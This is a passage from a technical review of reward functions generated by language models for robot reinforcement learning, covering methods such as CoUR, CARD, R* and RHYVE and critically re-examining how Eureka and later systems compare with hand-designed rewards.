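A second model, trained on code, estimates how similar the meanings are. If the score is high, the language model rewrites the term. This could expose a guess about which entries in a list of 108 numbers describe a robot's legs, because independent guesses would probably differ. It can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Such mistakes are a realistic concern, because in both Eureka and ICPL, GPT models wrote penalties that shrink as the penalised quantity grows.

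CoUR then uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the numbers in each term. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts how well untried settings would do and how uncertain each prediction is, and uses this to choose the next test. It suits reward design because every test requires training or running a policy. Mo found that five sampling steps were enough for most tasks.

Tuning the terms separately takes far fewer tests. With four numbers and five possible values for each, testing one number at a time takes 20 tests, while testing every combination takes 625. But the best setting for one term may depend on the others, especially when they conflict. For example, a robot rewarded only for balance can score perfectly by standing still. The system therefore still has to find good weights when it recombines the terms.

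On nine single-robot tasks, CoUR scored 5.62, Text2Reward 2.78 and Eureka 2.66, on a scale where the hand-designed rewards score 1. On 20 tasks with two robot hands, the success rates were 65.6% for CoUR, 56.9% for Text2Reward and 55.3% for Eureka.

Mo attributes a 12.4% improvement on the single-robot tasks to tuning the terms separately. Without it, CoUR would still score about 5.0, so separate tuning can't be the main reason CoUR scored twice as high as the other systems. Mo reports that the uncertainty score cut training iterations by 20%, not that it raised the final score. Most of the lead must therefore have another cause, perhaps a different language model or set-up. Comparing Bayesian optimisation with a language model that picks the numbers directly is more informative. Bayesian optimisation converged 35% faster on the single-robot tasks and needed 25% less computation for similar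 results.

### Weights from comparisons

*R∗* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tunes the numbers in a reward function without relying directly on the task score. The system keeps a population of reward functions built from modules. A language model alters the modules, and the system recombines them. The language model also writes several critics, short programs that pick the better of two pieces of recorded movement. Preference learning then adjusts the numbers so that the preferred piece tends to earn more reward.

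In *R∗*, a comparison counts only if at least three of five critics agree. With only two options, at least three always will, so this rule can remove doubtful comparisons only if critics may also declare a tie. Voting still reduces random mistakes. If each critic is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. But the same language model writes all five critics, so they may misunderstand the task in the same way.

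On eight simulated tasks, agents trained on these rewards learned faster and had higher final success than agents trained on Eureka's. The rewards also outperformed hand-designed ones. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) describes an earlier method that similarly corrects the numbers in a reward function during training when the function ranks behaviours differently from the language model. Both methods can correct a bad weight that the task score is slow to reveal, if the model's comparisons are right.

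### Checking the order before training

A trajectory is the record of what an agent observed and did in one attempt. Applying a new reward function to stored trajectories takes far less computation than training a policy, and a reward function that ranks failures above successes is clearly suspect. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, built this check into a system called CARD. For each trajectory of T steps, it calculates

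A = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) / T

A reward function passes the strict version of the test if every successful trajectory has a higher A than every failed one. In practice, CARD accepts the function if more than 80% of the comparisons are correct. If the function fails, CARD skips training and gives the model the percentage and two example trajectories. The first reward function always gets a training run, because there are no trajectories to test it on yet.

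With two revisions per task, CARD matched or beat the hand-designed reward on ten of 12 robot tasks. It used about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka, mainly because it made 3 requests to the model instead of 96. The ranking test could save at most two training runs per task. In a door-unlocking task, the first revision didn't help. After feedback from the ranking test, GPT-4 added a reward of 10 for completing the task, and the success rate rose considerably.

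Dividing the total reward by the number of steps stops long failures from scoring well just because they last longer, but it also hides reward flooding. In the DoorKey puzzle described earlier, an agent that circled for 640 steps could collect 6.4 from a bonus for moving forward, while one that finished in 18 steps earned at most 1.33. Per step, that is 0.01 for circling and up to 0.074 for finishing, so the reward function would pass the test.

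Discounting makes the test even more lenient. A reward of 1 at every step contains no information about the task. But with γ = 0.99, a 50-step success gets an A of 0.79 and a 500-step failure gets 0.20, so this reward function passes too.

### A score for partial agreement

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward function's ranking with a person's and don't divide by length. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

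σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only in the reward function's ranking, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, as long as the trajectories being compared have the same distribution of starting states.

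Suppose the invented robot from the section on weighted sums produces four trajectories of equal length, which a person ranks from best to worst as running, a two-legged hop, standing still and falling over. The fall scores 0.2 for velocity, 0 for balance, 0.4 for deviation and 0.2 for action. The other three trajectories have the same scores as before.

| Trajectory | Person's rank | Weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | Weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | Weights 0.3, 0.6, 0.05, 0.05 |
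|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 1 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Two-legged hop | 2 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Stand still | 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Fall over | 4 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.03 |
| Alignment | | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Four trajectories make six pairs. The first set of weights reverses only one pair, running and hopping, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The second set reverses three pairs, so its coefficient is 0. If both running and hopping reached the finish line, CARD's test would accept the first set, because it checks only that successes rank above failures.

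The third set of weights orders the first four films correctly, but it gives a film of the one-legged hop a score of 0.695. If that film is added and the person ranks it just below the two-legged hop, two of the ten pairs are in the wrong order and the coefficient falls to 0.6. The test missed this error before because none of the first four films showed the one-legged hop. As the earlier section showed, no positive weights can put running ahead of the one-legged hop, so this test can reveal that a term is missing, but a weight search can't supply it.

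Other errors can be fixed by changing the weights. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten earns 4 on average, more than a parked car, though most people would rather leave the car parked. With a crash penalty larger than 90, the parked car would earn more.

The researchers took trajectories from agents partly trained on different reward functions, so that the sample would cover varied behaviour. In the hunger-and-thirst grid world, the coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with those from 1,200. A humanoid can move in many more ways than an agent on a 4 × 4 grid, so 12 trajectories may not be enough to cover its behaviour.

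Muslimani and colleagues then asked 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for the grid world. Everyone could see a ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% with both the coefficient and a chart. They also found the task easier when they had the coefficient.

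The researchers took the ranking from the task's own score instead of an expert's preferences, and used the same score to judge the choices. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people apply a reliable ranking, but it didn't test rankings that were inconsistent or wrong.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) had people tune reward functions for an agent that must land on a pad. Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time when people tuned the rewards with the coefficient, and 20% of the time when people tuned them without it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The study assumed that the available reward terms were enough to express the goal, so it didn't test what happens when one is missing.

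A person's ranking might also help decide when to end an automated search, which *R²E* lists as an open question. If the fitness score keeps rising while agreement with the ranking falls, the search may have started to exploit a gap in the fitness function. This would work only if the search never used the ranking to choose its rewards.

### Comparing rewards in the middle of training

A reward function can rank finished trajectories correctly and still be useless to a policy that has just begun training. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies how the best choice of reward changes as a policy improves. Its method pauses training, makes identical copies of the policy and the rest of the learning state, and trains each copy briefly on a different reward function. It then scores all the copies on the task. If one reward consistently gives the best results at first and another does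 later, the system switches from the first to the second. If the results are unclear, it doesn't force a switch.

The main test used a simulated robot arm that had to open a cabinet, with three hand-designed rewards to choose from. The researchers considered a comparison reliable if the same reward won at least 75% of the repeats by a clear margin. No comparison met this standard at the first checkpoint, 500. At checkpoint 1,000, comparisons were reliable when the copies trained for 200 or 400 updates, but not when they trained for 50 or 100.

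At checkpoint 1,500, one reward was reliably better in the comparisons with 50 and 100 updates, but another was reliably better in the comparison with 400. At checkpoint 2,000, none of the four training lengths gave a reliable result. A search that scores candidates after short training runs could therefore pick a different reward if the runs were longer.

The researchers also trained policies from start to finish, with eight seeds for each schedule. Some schedules began with a reward that gave frequent guidance, then switched to one closer to the real task. The table shows average success at its peak and at the end of training.

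| Schedule | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task reward throughout, with extra training | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Short period of guidance, then task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Guidance for twice as long, then task reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The second row adds as much training as the comparisons between rewards would have used, which closes most of the gap in peak success. Even without the extra training, a gap as large as the one between 0.215 and 0.389 would occur by chance about 30% of the time (p = 0.305). The benefit at the end of training is more convincing, since extra training didn't improve final success.

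The comparisons may not have been needed to find this schedule. If the paper counts the short period of guidance in the same units as the checkpoints, it lasted 50 updates, and the switch came long before the first reliable comparison.

For rewards written by language models, the benefit depended on which rewards were available. The same short period of guidance raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639 with one group of generated rewards, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 with another. In a ball-balancing task, every schedule reached the maximum score, so switching could not improve it. In a cube-stacking task, no schedule achieved meaningful success, and the comparisons could not reveal a useful reward because none of the candidates was useful.

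## Generated and hand-designed rewards compared

The best-known comparison of generated and hand-designed rewards is still the one Ma and colleagues published with Eureka in 2023. On each of 29 simulated tasks, they compared Eureka's reward function with the one that shipped with the benchmark. Nine tasks came from Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's robot simulator, and ranged from balancing a pole to running. The other 20 came from a benchmark in which two robot hands work together. Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

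The 83% includes ties. Eureka matched or exceeded the hand-designed reward on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, or 24 of 29 tasks in total.

Each reward's score was the average of five training runs, using the best of ten checkpoints from each run. The same method applied to generated and hand-designed rewards, but it favours rewards whose policies improve and then get worse. On the two-handed tasks, Eureka's training curves were less smooth on average than those of the hand-designed rewards, but its lead was still statistically significant.

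### What the 52% measures

The average uses a normalised score:

(generated − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Here "sparse" is the score of policies trained on the fitness function, and "human" is the score of policies trained on the hand-designed reward, so a tie with the hand-designed reward normally gives 1. If the hand-designed reward does barely better than the fitness function, the denominator is tiny and the normalized score can become very large.

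In FrankaCabinet, a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, one of Eureka's rewards had a normalised score of 11.98. When Gao and colleagues ran the same task for RF-Agent, the success rate was 0.04 with the sparse reward and 0.11 with the hand-designed one. On those figures, each point of normalised score equals only 7 percentage points of success, so 11.98 corresponds to a success rate of about 0.88, which is a large improvement over a weak hand-designed baseline.

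Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. A score of 11.98 therefore contributes about 7 percentage points to the 52%, instead of the 38 it would contribute without the limit. Weak baselines can still have a large influence, because seven or eight tasks at the limit of 3 would produce the whole 52% even if the generated and hand-designed rewards tied on all the others. The lower limit also hides bad failures, because a reward that does much worse than the sparse one still counts as 0.

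Gao and colleagues reported averages without such limits. The last column below, calculated from their scores for each task, shows how much these averages depend on FrankaCabinet.

| System and model | Average over seven Isaac tasks | Without FrankaCabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, GPT-4o mini | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Eureka, GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.34 |

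With GPT-4o, RF-Agent's lead over the hand-designed rewards falls from 168% to 34%. Most of the remaining lead comes from two tasks in which a robot hand turns an object. On the other four tasks, which involve walking, running and flying, RF-Agent averages about 1.07.

### Results since Eureka

Eureka did worse than Ma and colleagues had reported when Gao and colleagues ran it with 80 candidate rewards per task. With GPT-4o mini, it beat the hand-designed reward on only three of the seven Isaac tasks. With GPT-4o, it won on five but lost on the two running tasks, Ant and Humanoid. Ma and colleagues used an older model, but their headline results take the best of five searches, or 400 candidates. The larger budget is a likely reason for their better results.

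Gao and colleagues also tested ten two-handed tasks, with 512 candidates each, and grouped them by how well the hand-designed reward worked. All the automated systems did well on the tasks where it worked poorly. Where it worked well, RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded it, but Eureka had less than half its success rate on several tasks, including stacking blocks and placing an object in a bucket. Whether generated rewards beat human ones therefore depends heavily on which human rewards they are compared with.

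Text2Reward compares generated and expert rewards without any search. Xie and colleagues trained policies on GPT-4's reward functions for 17 manipulation tasks, without revising the functions after training. The generated rewards did worse than the expert rewards on four tasks and similarly or better on the other 13. On four of those 13, the policy learned faster or succeeded more often. This is a good result for first drafts, although experts had written the descriptions of the environments and, for some prompts, an example reward from another task.

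Xie and colleagues also generated rewards for six new movements, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. The researchers judged success from videos, and the success rates were between 94% and 100%. There were no expert rewards for these movements, so the results can't show whether generated or expert rewards work better.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) measures how much a typical search differs from the best one. It reports ten complete searches per task, with 40 candidates each, for Eureka and for the paper's own system, LEARN-Opt. LEARN-Opt replaces the human-written fitness function with three programs, which a language model writes from a description of the task. These programs evaluate the trained policies and choose the best reward by majority vote. Both systems used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model.

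Cardenoso and Caarls then retrained policies on each search's final reward, with four random seeds that the search had not used. Lower numbers are better in the first two rows of this table.

| Task and measure | Hand-designed | Eureka, average | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, squared angle error × 1,000 | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
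| Quadcopter, distance from target | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

On all five tasks, the average search produced a worse reward than the hand-designed one. The best of ten searches did better on four tasks, but Cardenoso and Caarls chose it using the same test scores they reported, which favours lucky results. If search results follow a normal distribution, the best of ten should be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. For Eureka's humanoid rewards, that would be a speed of 5.82, close to the 5.90 the best one achieved.

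Eureka did badly on the cabinet task, where it had scored 11.98 in the original study. Cardenoso and Caarls think the excerpt from the source code gave the model too little information about the goal. The hand-designed reward was also unreliable, with a standard deviation of 0.35 across the four seeds.

The searches had trained every candidate with the same random seed, and some rewards worked better with that seed than with others. LEARN-Opt's cabinet rewards averaged 0.36 with the original seed but only 0.15 with new ones. This hardly matters to someone who only needs one good policy, but it does matter if the reward function is meant for reuse.

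STRIDE provides little evidence about hand-designed rewards. Wu and colleagues conclude that it outperforms them, but they report scores only for Eureka and for two versions of STRIDE, one of which started from a human reward. STRIDE's lead over Eureka is also hard to interpret. They describe an average improvement of about 250%, which would mean 3.5 times Eureka's score, but on the roughest terrain they describe a score of about 250% of Eureka's, or 2.5 times.

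They also list success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for STRIDE over three rounds, and 0.7 in every round for the version that started from a human reward. These may be the shares of generated code that ran without errors, which Wu and colleagues also measured. Each round had ten drafts, so such shares would be multiples of 0.1, as all of these rates are.

### Rewards that experts had tuned for longer

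*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared generated rewards with a stronger hand-designed reward, which an earlier project had carefully tuned. A robot hand with touch sensors had to turn an object while holding it clear of the palm, with the palm facing up and with it facing down. Field and colleagues kept the earlier project's training stages, including the gradual increase in difficulty, and replaced only the reward.

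Field and colleagues tried Eureka's original prompt with five language models, and it failed with all of them. The best of these rewards produced only 0.18 rotations per episode. They then listed all the available variables for the model and let it choose the size of the bonus for success and the penalty for ending an episode early. With these changes, the best generated reward produced 5.48 rotations per episode, compared with 4.92 for the hand-designed one.

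In simulation, the generated reward led to faster turning but less lasting control. Its episodes ended after 24.1 seconds out of a possible 30, compared with 27.2 for the hand-designed reward. An episode ends early when the robot strays too far from the task, so someone who cares most about keeping hold of the object might prefer the hand-designed reward. On the physical hand, however, Field and colleagues report that the generated rewards improved both speed and stability.

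The generated rewards were also much simpler. The best ones used between 5 and 12 variables and at most 43 lines of code, while the hand-designed reward used 66 variables and 111 lines. Shorter code is easier for people to check. But the system still needed human trial and error, since Field and colleagues chose their task description after testing simpler and more detailed ones.

Experts had also refined GT Sophy's reward over time, and only three of the ten Gran Turismo searches by Ma, Subramanian and colleagues produced agents that finished ahead of GT Sophy on average. Each search trained 20 agents for 300 epochs (blocks of training), a total of 6,000 epochs, which is four times as many as a final agent needed. Training one GT Sophy agent takes about ten days. The result is still impressive because the searches had no fitness function.

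In DrEureka's trials on a physical four-legged robot, the generated and hand-designed rewards performed about equally well when both used the same randomised physics. Generated rewards can therefore compete with carefully tuned ones, but their lead is much smaller than the benchmark averages suggest.

### A search against a single function

The main problem with these comparisons is that Eureka's headline result for a task comes from the best of 400 candidates, while the hand-designed reward is a single fixed function. If candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 80 is about 2.4 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 400 is about 3 above it. A language model's typical reward could therefore be much worse than an expert's, and its best one could still score higher.

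Eureka's results fit this explanation. The best rewards from its first round did worse on average than the hand-designed ones, but those from later rounds did better. This is good evidence that the search as a whole works, but not that GPT-4 understands reward design better than experts do.

The hand-designed rewards also came from trial and error, but nobody recorded how much. Their designers may have stopped once the task was learnable, because a benchmark needs a working reward, not the best possible one. *RDA* (2026) describes the rewards supplied with ManiSkill and HumanoidBench as a strong baseline, yet agents trained with the HumanoidBench rewards succeeded in only 5% of episodes. In the grid-world experiments, agents trained with one hand-designed reward succeeded in 29% of episodes.

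Eureka also has an advantage because its final score uses the same measure that guided its search. In another simulator, MuJoCo, Ma and colleagues scored humanoids only on speed. The one trained on Eureka's reward ran at 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the one trained on the official reward. The official reward also penalises large actions, so the second robot may have been slower partly because the reward's designers wanted more than speed.

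The training settings favored the hand-designed rewards. Ma and colleagues used PPO settings that the benchmarks' designers had tuned for the hand-designed rewards, and Xie and colleagues tuned their settings for the expert rewards. The generated rewards might have done better with settings tuned for them. When Booth and colleagues changed only the discount factor in their grid world, the ranking of reward functions changed almost completely.

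A model might also have seen the hand-designed rewards in its training data. Ma and colleagues considered this unlikely for GPT-4, because both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when its training data ended. This argument doesn't cover newer models such as GPT-4o.

A fairer test, which none of these studies ran, would give experts the same number of training runs as the language model, then score both on a measure that neither had used.

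### When the two rewards disagree

Ma and colleagues tested whether Eureka was only rewriting familiar rewards by calculating both the generated and the hand-designed reward for every step of a training run. The correlation between the two was mostly weak, and weaker on harder tasks. In a few cases it was negative, even though the generated reward scored better. One generated reward for ShadowHand, a robot hand that turns an object, had a correlation of −0.26 and a normalised score of 1.45. The FrankaCabinet reward with the score of 11.98 had a correlation of −0.30.

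Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that Eureka can discover principles that run counter to human intuition. But two sensible rewards for the same goal can be negatively correlated. Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from a door and covers 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres in four steps. A reward equal to the distance covered in each step gives 4, 3, 2 and 1. A penalty equal to the distance remaining after each step gives −6, −3, −1 and 0. Both encourage the robot to reach the door, but their correlation is −0.98.

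The ShadowHand reward looks more like a mistake than a discovery. It compares the object's orientation with the target by multiplying two sets of four numbers pair by pair and adding the products. The sum q is 1 or −1 when the object is aligned, because reversing all four signs describes the same orientation. It is 0 when the object is half a turn away. The rotation reward is

exp(−0.5 × min(q, 1 − q))

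An aligned object therefore gets 1 or about 1.65, depending on an arbitrary sign, and an object half a turn away also gets 1. According to a comment in the code, the minimum keeps the value between 0 and 1, but the value ranges from −1 to 0.5.

This reward may have beaten the hand-designed one partly because of code that people had written. Field and colleagues mention that Eureka originally added a fixed bonus for success to the generated reward. If this run included the bonus, the policy earned extra reward for correct alignment whatever the generated code did.

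The FrankaCabinet reward has two terms for approaching and grasping the handle, neither of which can exceed 1, and a third term equal to exp(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open. At x = 0.39, the threshold for success, the third term is about 2,400, so the reward depends almost entirely on how far the drawer is open and very little on how the robot opens it. The negative correlation may mean that the robot found a method that the hand-designed reward scores lower. The success rate can't show whether that method would be acceptable on a real cabinet.

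### Starting from a human reward

Ma and colleagues also tried starting Eureka from a hand-designed reward instead of its own first draft. They selected several two-handed tasks on which Eureka and the hand-designed rewards had performed differently, and the combination beat both on all of them. In their published examples, a single round of revision raised the success rate from 0.11 to 0.91 on Kettle and from 0.33 to 0.64 on CatchUnderarm, in which one hand throws an object to the other.

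The hand-designed Kettle reward had a flaw that its code makes visible:

R = 1 + u − d₁ − d₂

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the fingers of each hand to the handles of the kettle and the bucket. The bonus u is 0 until both distances are below 0.7. After that it equals 0.5 − 2D, where D is the distance from the spout to the bucket.

If D is more than 0.25, the "bonus" is negative, so the robot loses reward when it brings its hands close enough to both handles to activate the bonus. It has to get this close before it can pour. In the training run that GPT-4 received as feedback, the left hand mostly stayed too far away to activate the bonus.

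GPT-4 kept the same three distances but changed the bonus to 5(1 − 2D) and made the penalties for the hands much gentler. At D = 0.4, activating the bonus now adds 1 to the reward instead of subtracting 0.3. This probably explains much of the improvement. But the new reward still doesn't measure the water, and neither does the fitness function, so the score of 0.91 doesn't show that the robot learned to pour.

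In CatchUnderarm, GPT-4 changed only two numbers. The old and new rewards are

old: exp(−10d − 0.2θ)

new: exp(−12.5d − 0.1θ)

where d is the object's distance from its target position and θ is the error in its orientation. GPT-4 wrote that it would leave the distance term unchanged and try to make the reward more sensitive to rotation. Instead, it strengthened the distance term and halved the influence of rotation.

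The change raised the score because the fitness function checks only the object's position. The human designers evidently also wanted the object to face the right way, which the comparison did not measure. Some of the gain may also be noise, since success with the old reward peaked at 0.33 but had dropped to 0.03 by the last recorded checkpoint.

The results of the mixed approach led Ma and colleagues to suggest that people are good at choosing relevant variables but less good at combining them into a reward. Both examples fit this hypothesis, since GPT-4 kept the human variables. The mistakes that Booth and colleagues found in their grid world also fit it, since the variables were fixed and people still chose poor values.

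There is also evidence against the hypothesis. Ma and colleagues tested the earlier Language to Rewards method with equally weighted reward terms based on the human ones. It did much worse than the hand-designed rewards on complex tasks. For the humanoid, which was supposed to run as fast as possible, the model set a target speed of 3.6, and the normalised score was 0. The way people had combined the terms must therefore have helped, although the templates also restricted the model.

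The CatchUnderarm example suggests that Eureka succeeded because some benchmark rewards had not been tuned enough. An expert with the same number of training runs, or an ordinary search over two weights, could have found the same change. The mixed approach is still useful to anyone who already has a working reward, because it keeps what people know about the task and adds a search they may not have had time to do.

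The table compares the studies' designs and results. Budgets are per task unless stated otherwise.

| Study | Hand-designed baseline | Search budget | Metric | Result | Was behaviour judged as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (Eureka) | Benchmark rewards | 400 candidates | Task score | Level or better on 24 of 29 tasks | Only for one pair of humanoid videos |
| Xie and colleagues (Text2Reward) | Benchmark rewards | No search | Success and learning speed | Level or better on 13 of 17 tasks | Only on six tasks without a baseline |
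| Gao and colleagues (RF-Agent) | Benchmark rewards | 80 or 512 candidates | Task score | Better on all seven Isaac tasks with GPT-4o | No |
| Cardenoso and Caarls (LEARN-Opt) | Simulator's default rewards | Ten searches of 40 candidates | Task score with new seeds | Average search worse on all five tasks, best of ten better on four | No |
| Wu and colleagues (STRIDE) | No score reported | 300 candidates | Highest success score | Better than Eureka | Researchers described the gait |
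| Field and colleagues (Text2Touch) | Carefully tuned reward from an earlier project | 100 candidates per model and prompt | Rotations per episode | 5.48 against 4.92 | No, but episode length was measured |
| Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (Gran Turismo) | GT Sophy's reward, refined by experts | 20 trained agents per search | Finishing position | Three of ten searches ahead | Yes, by sportsmanship limits and human comparisons |
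| *RDA* | Benchmark rewards | 20 or 40 candidates | Success and alignment rate | Higher on both benchmarks | Yes, by a vision-language model |
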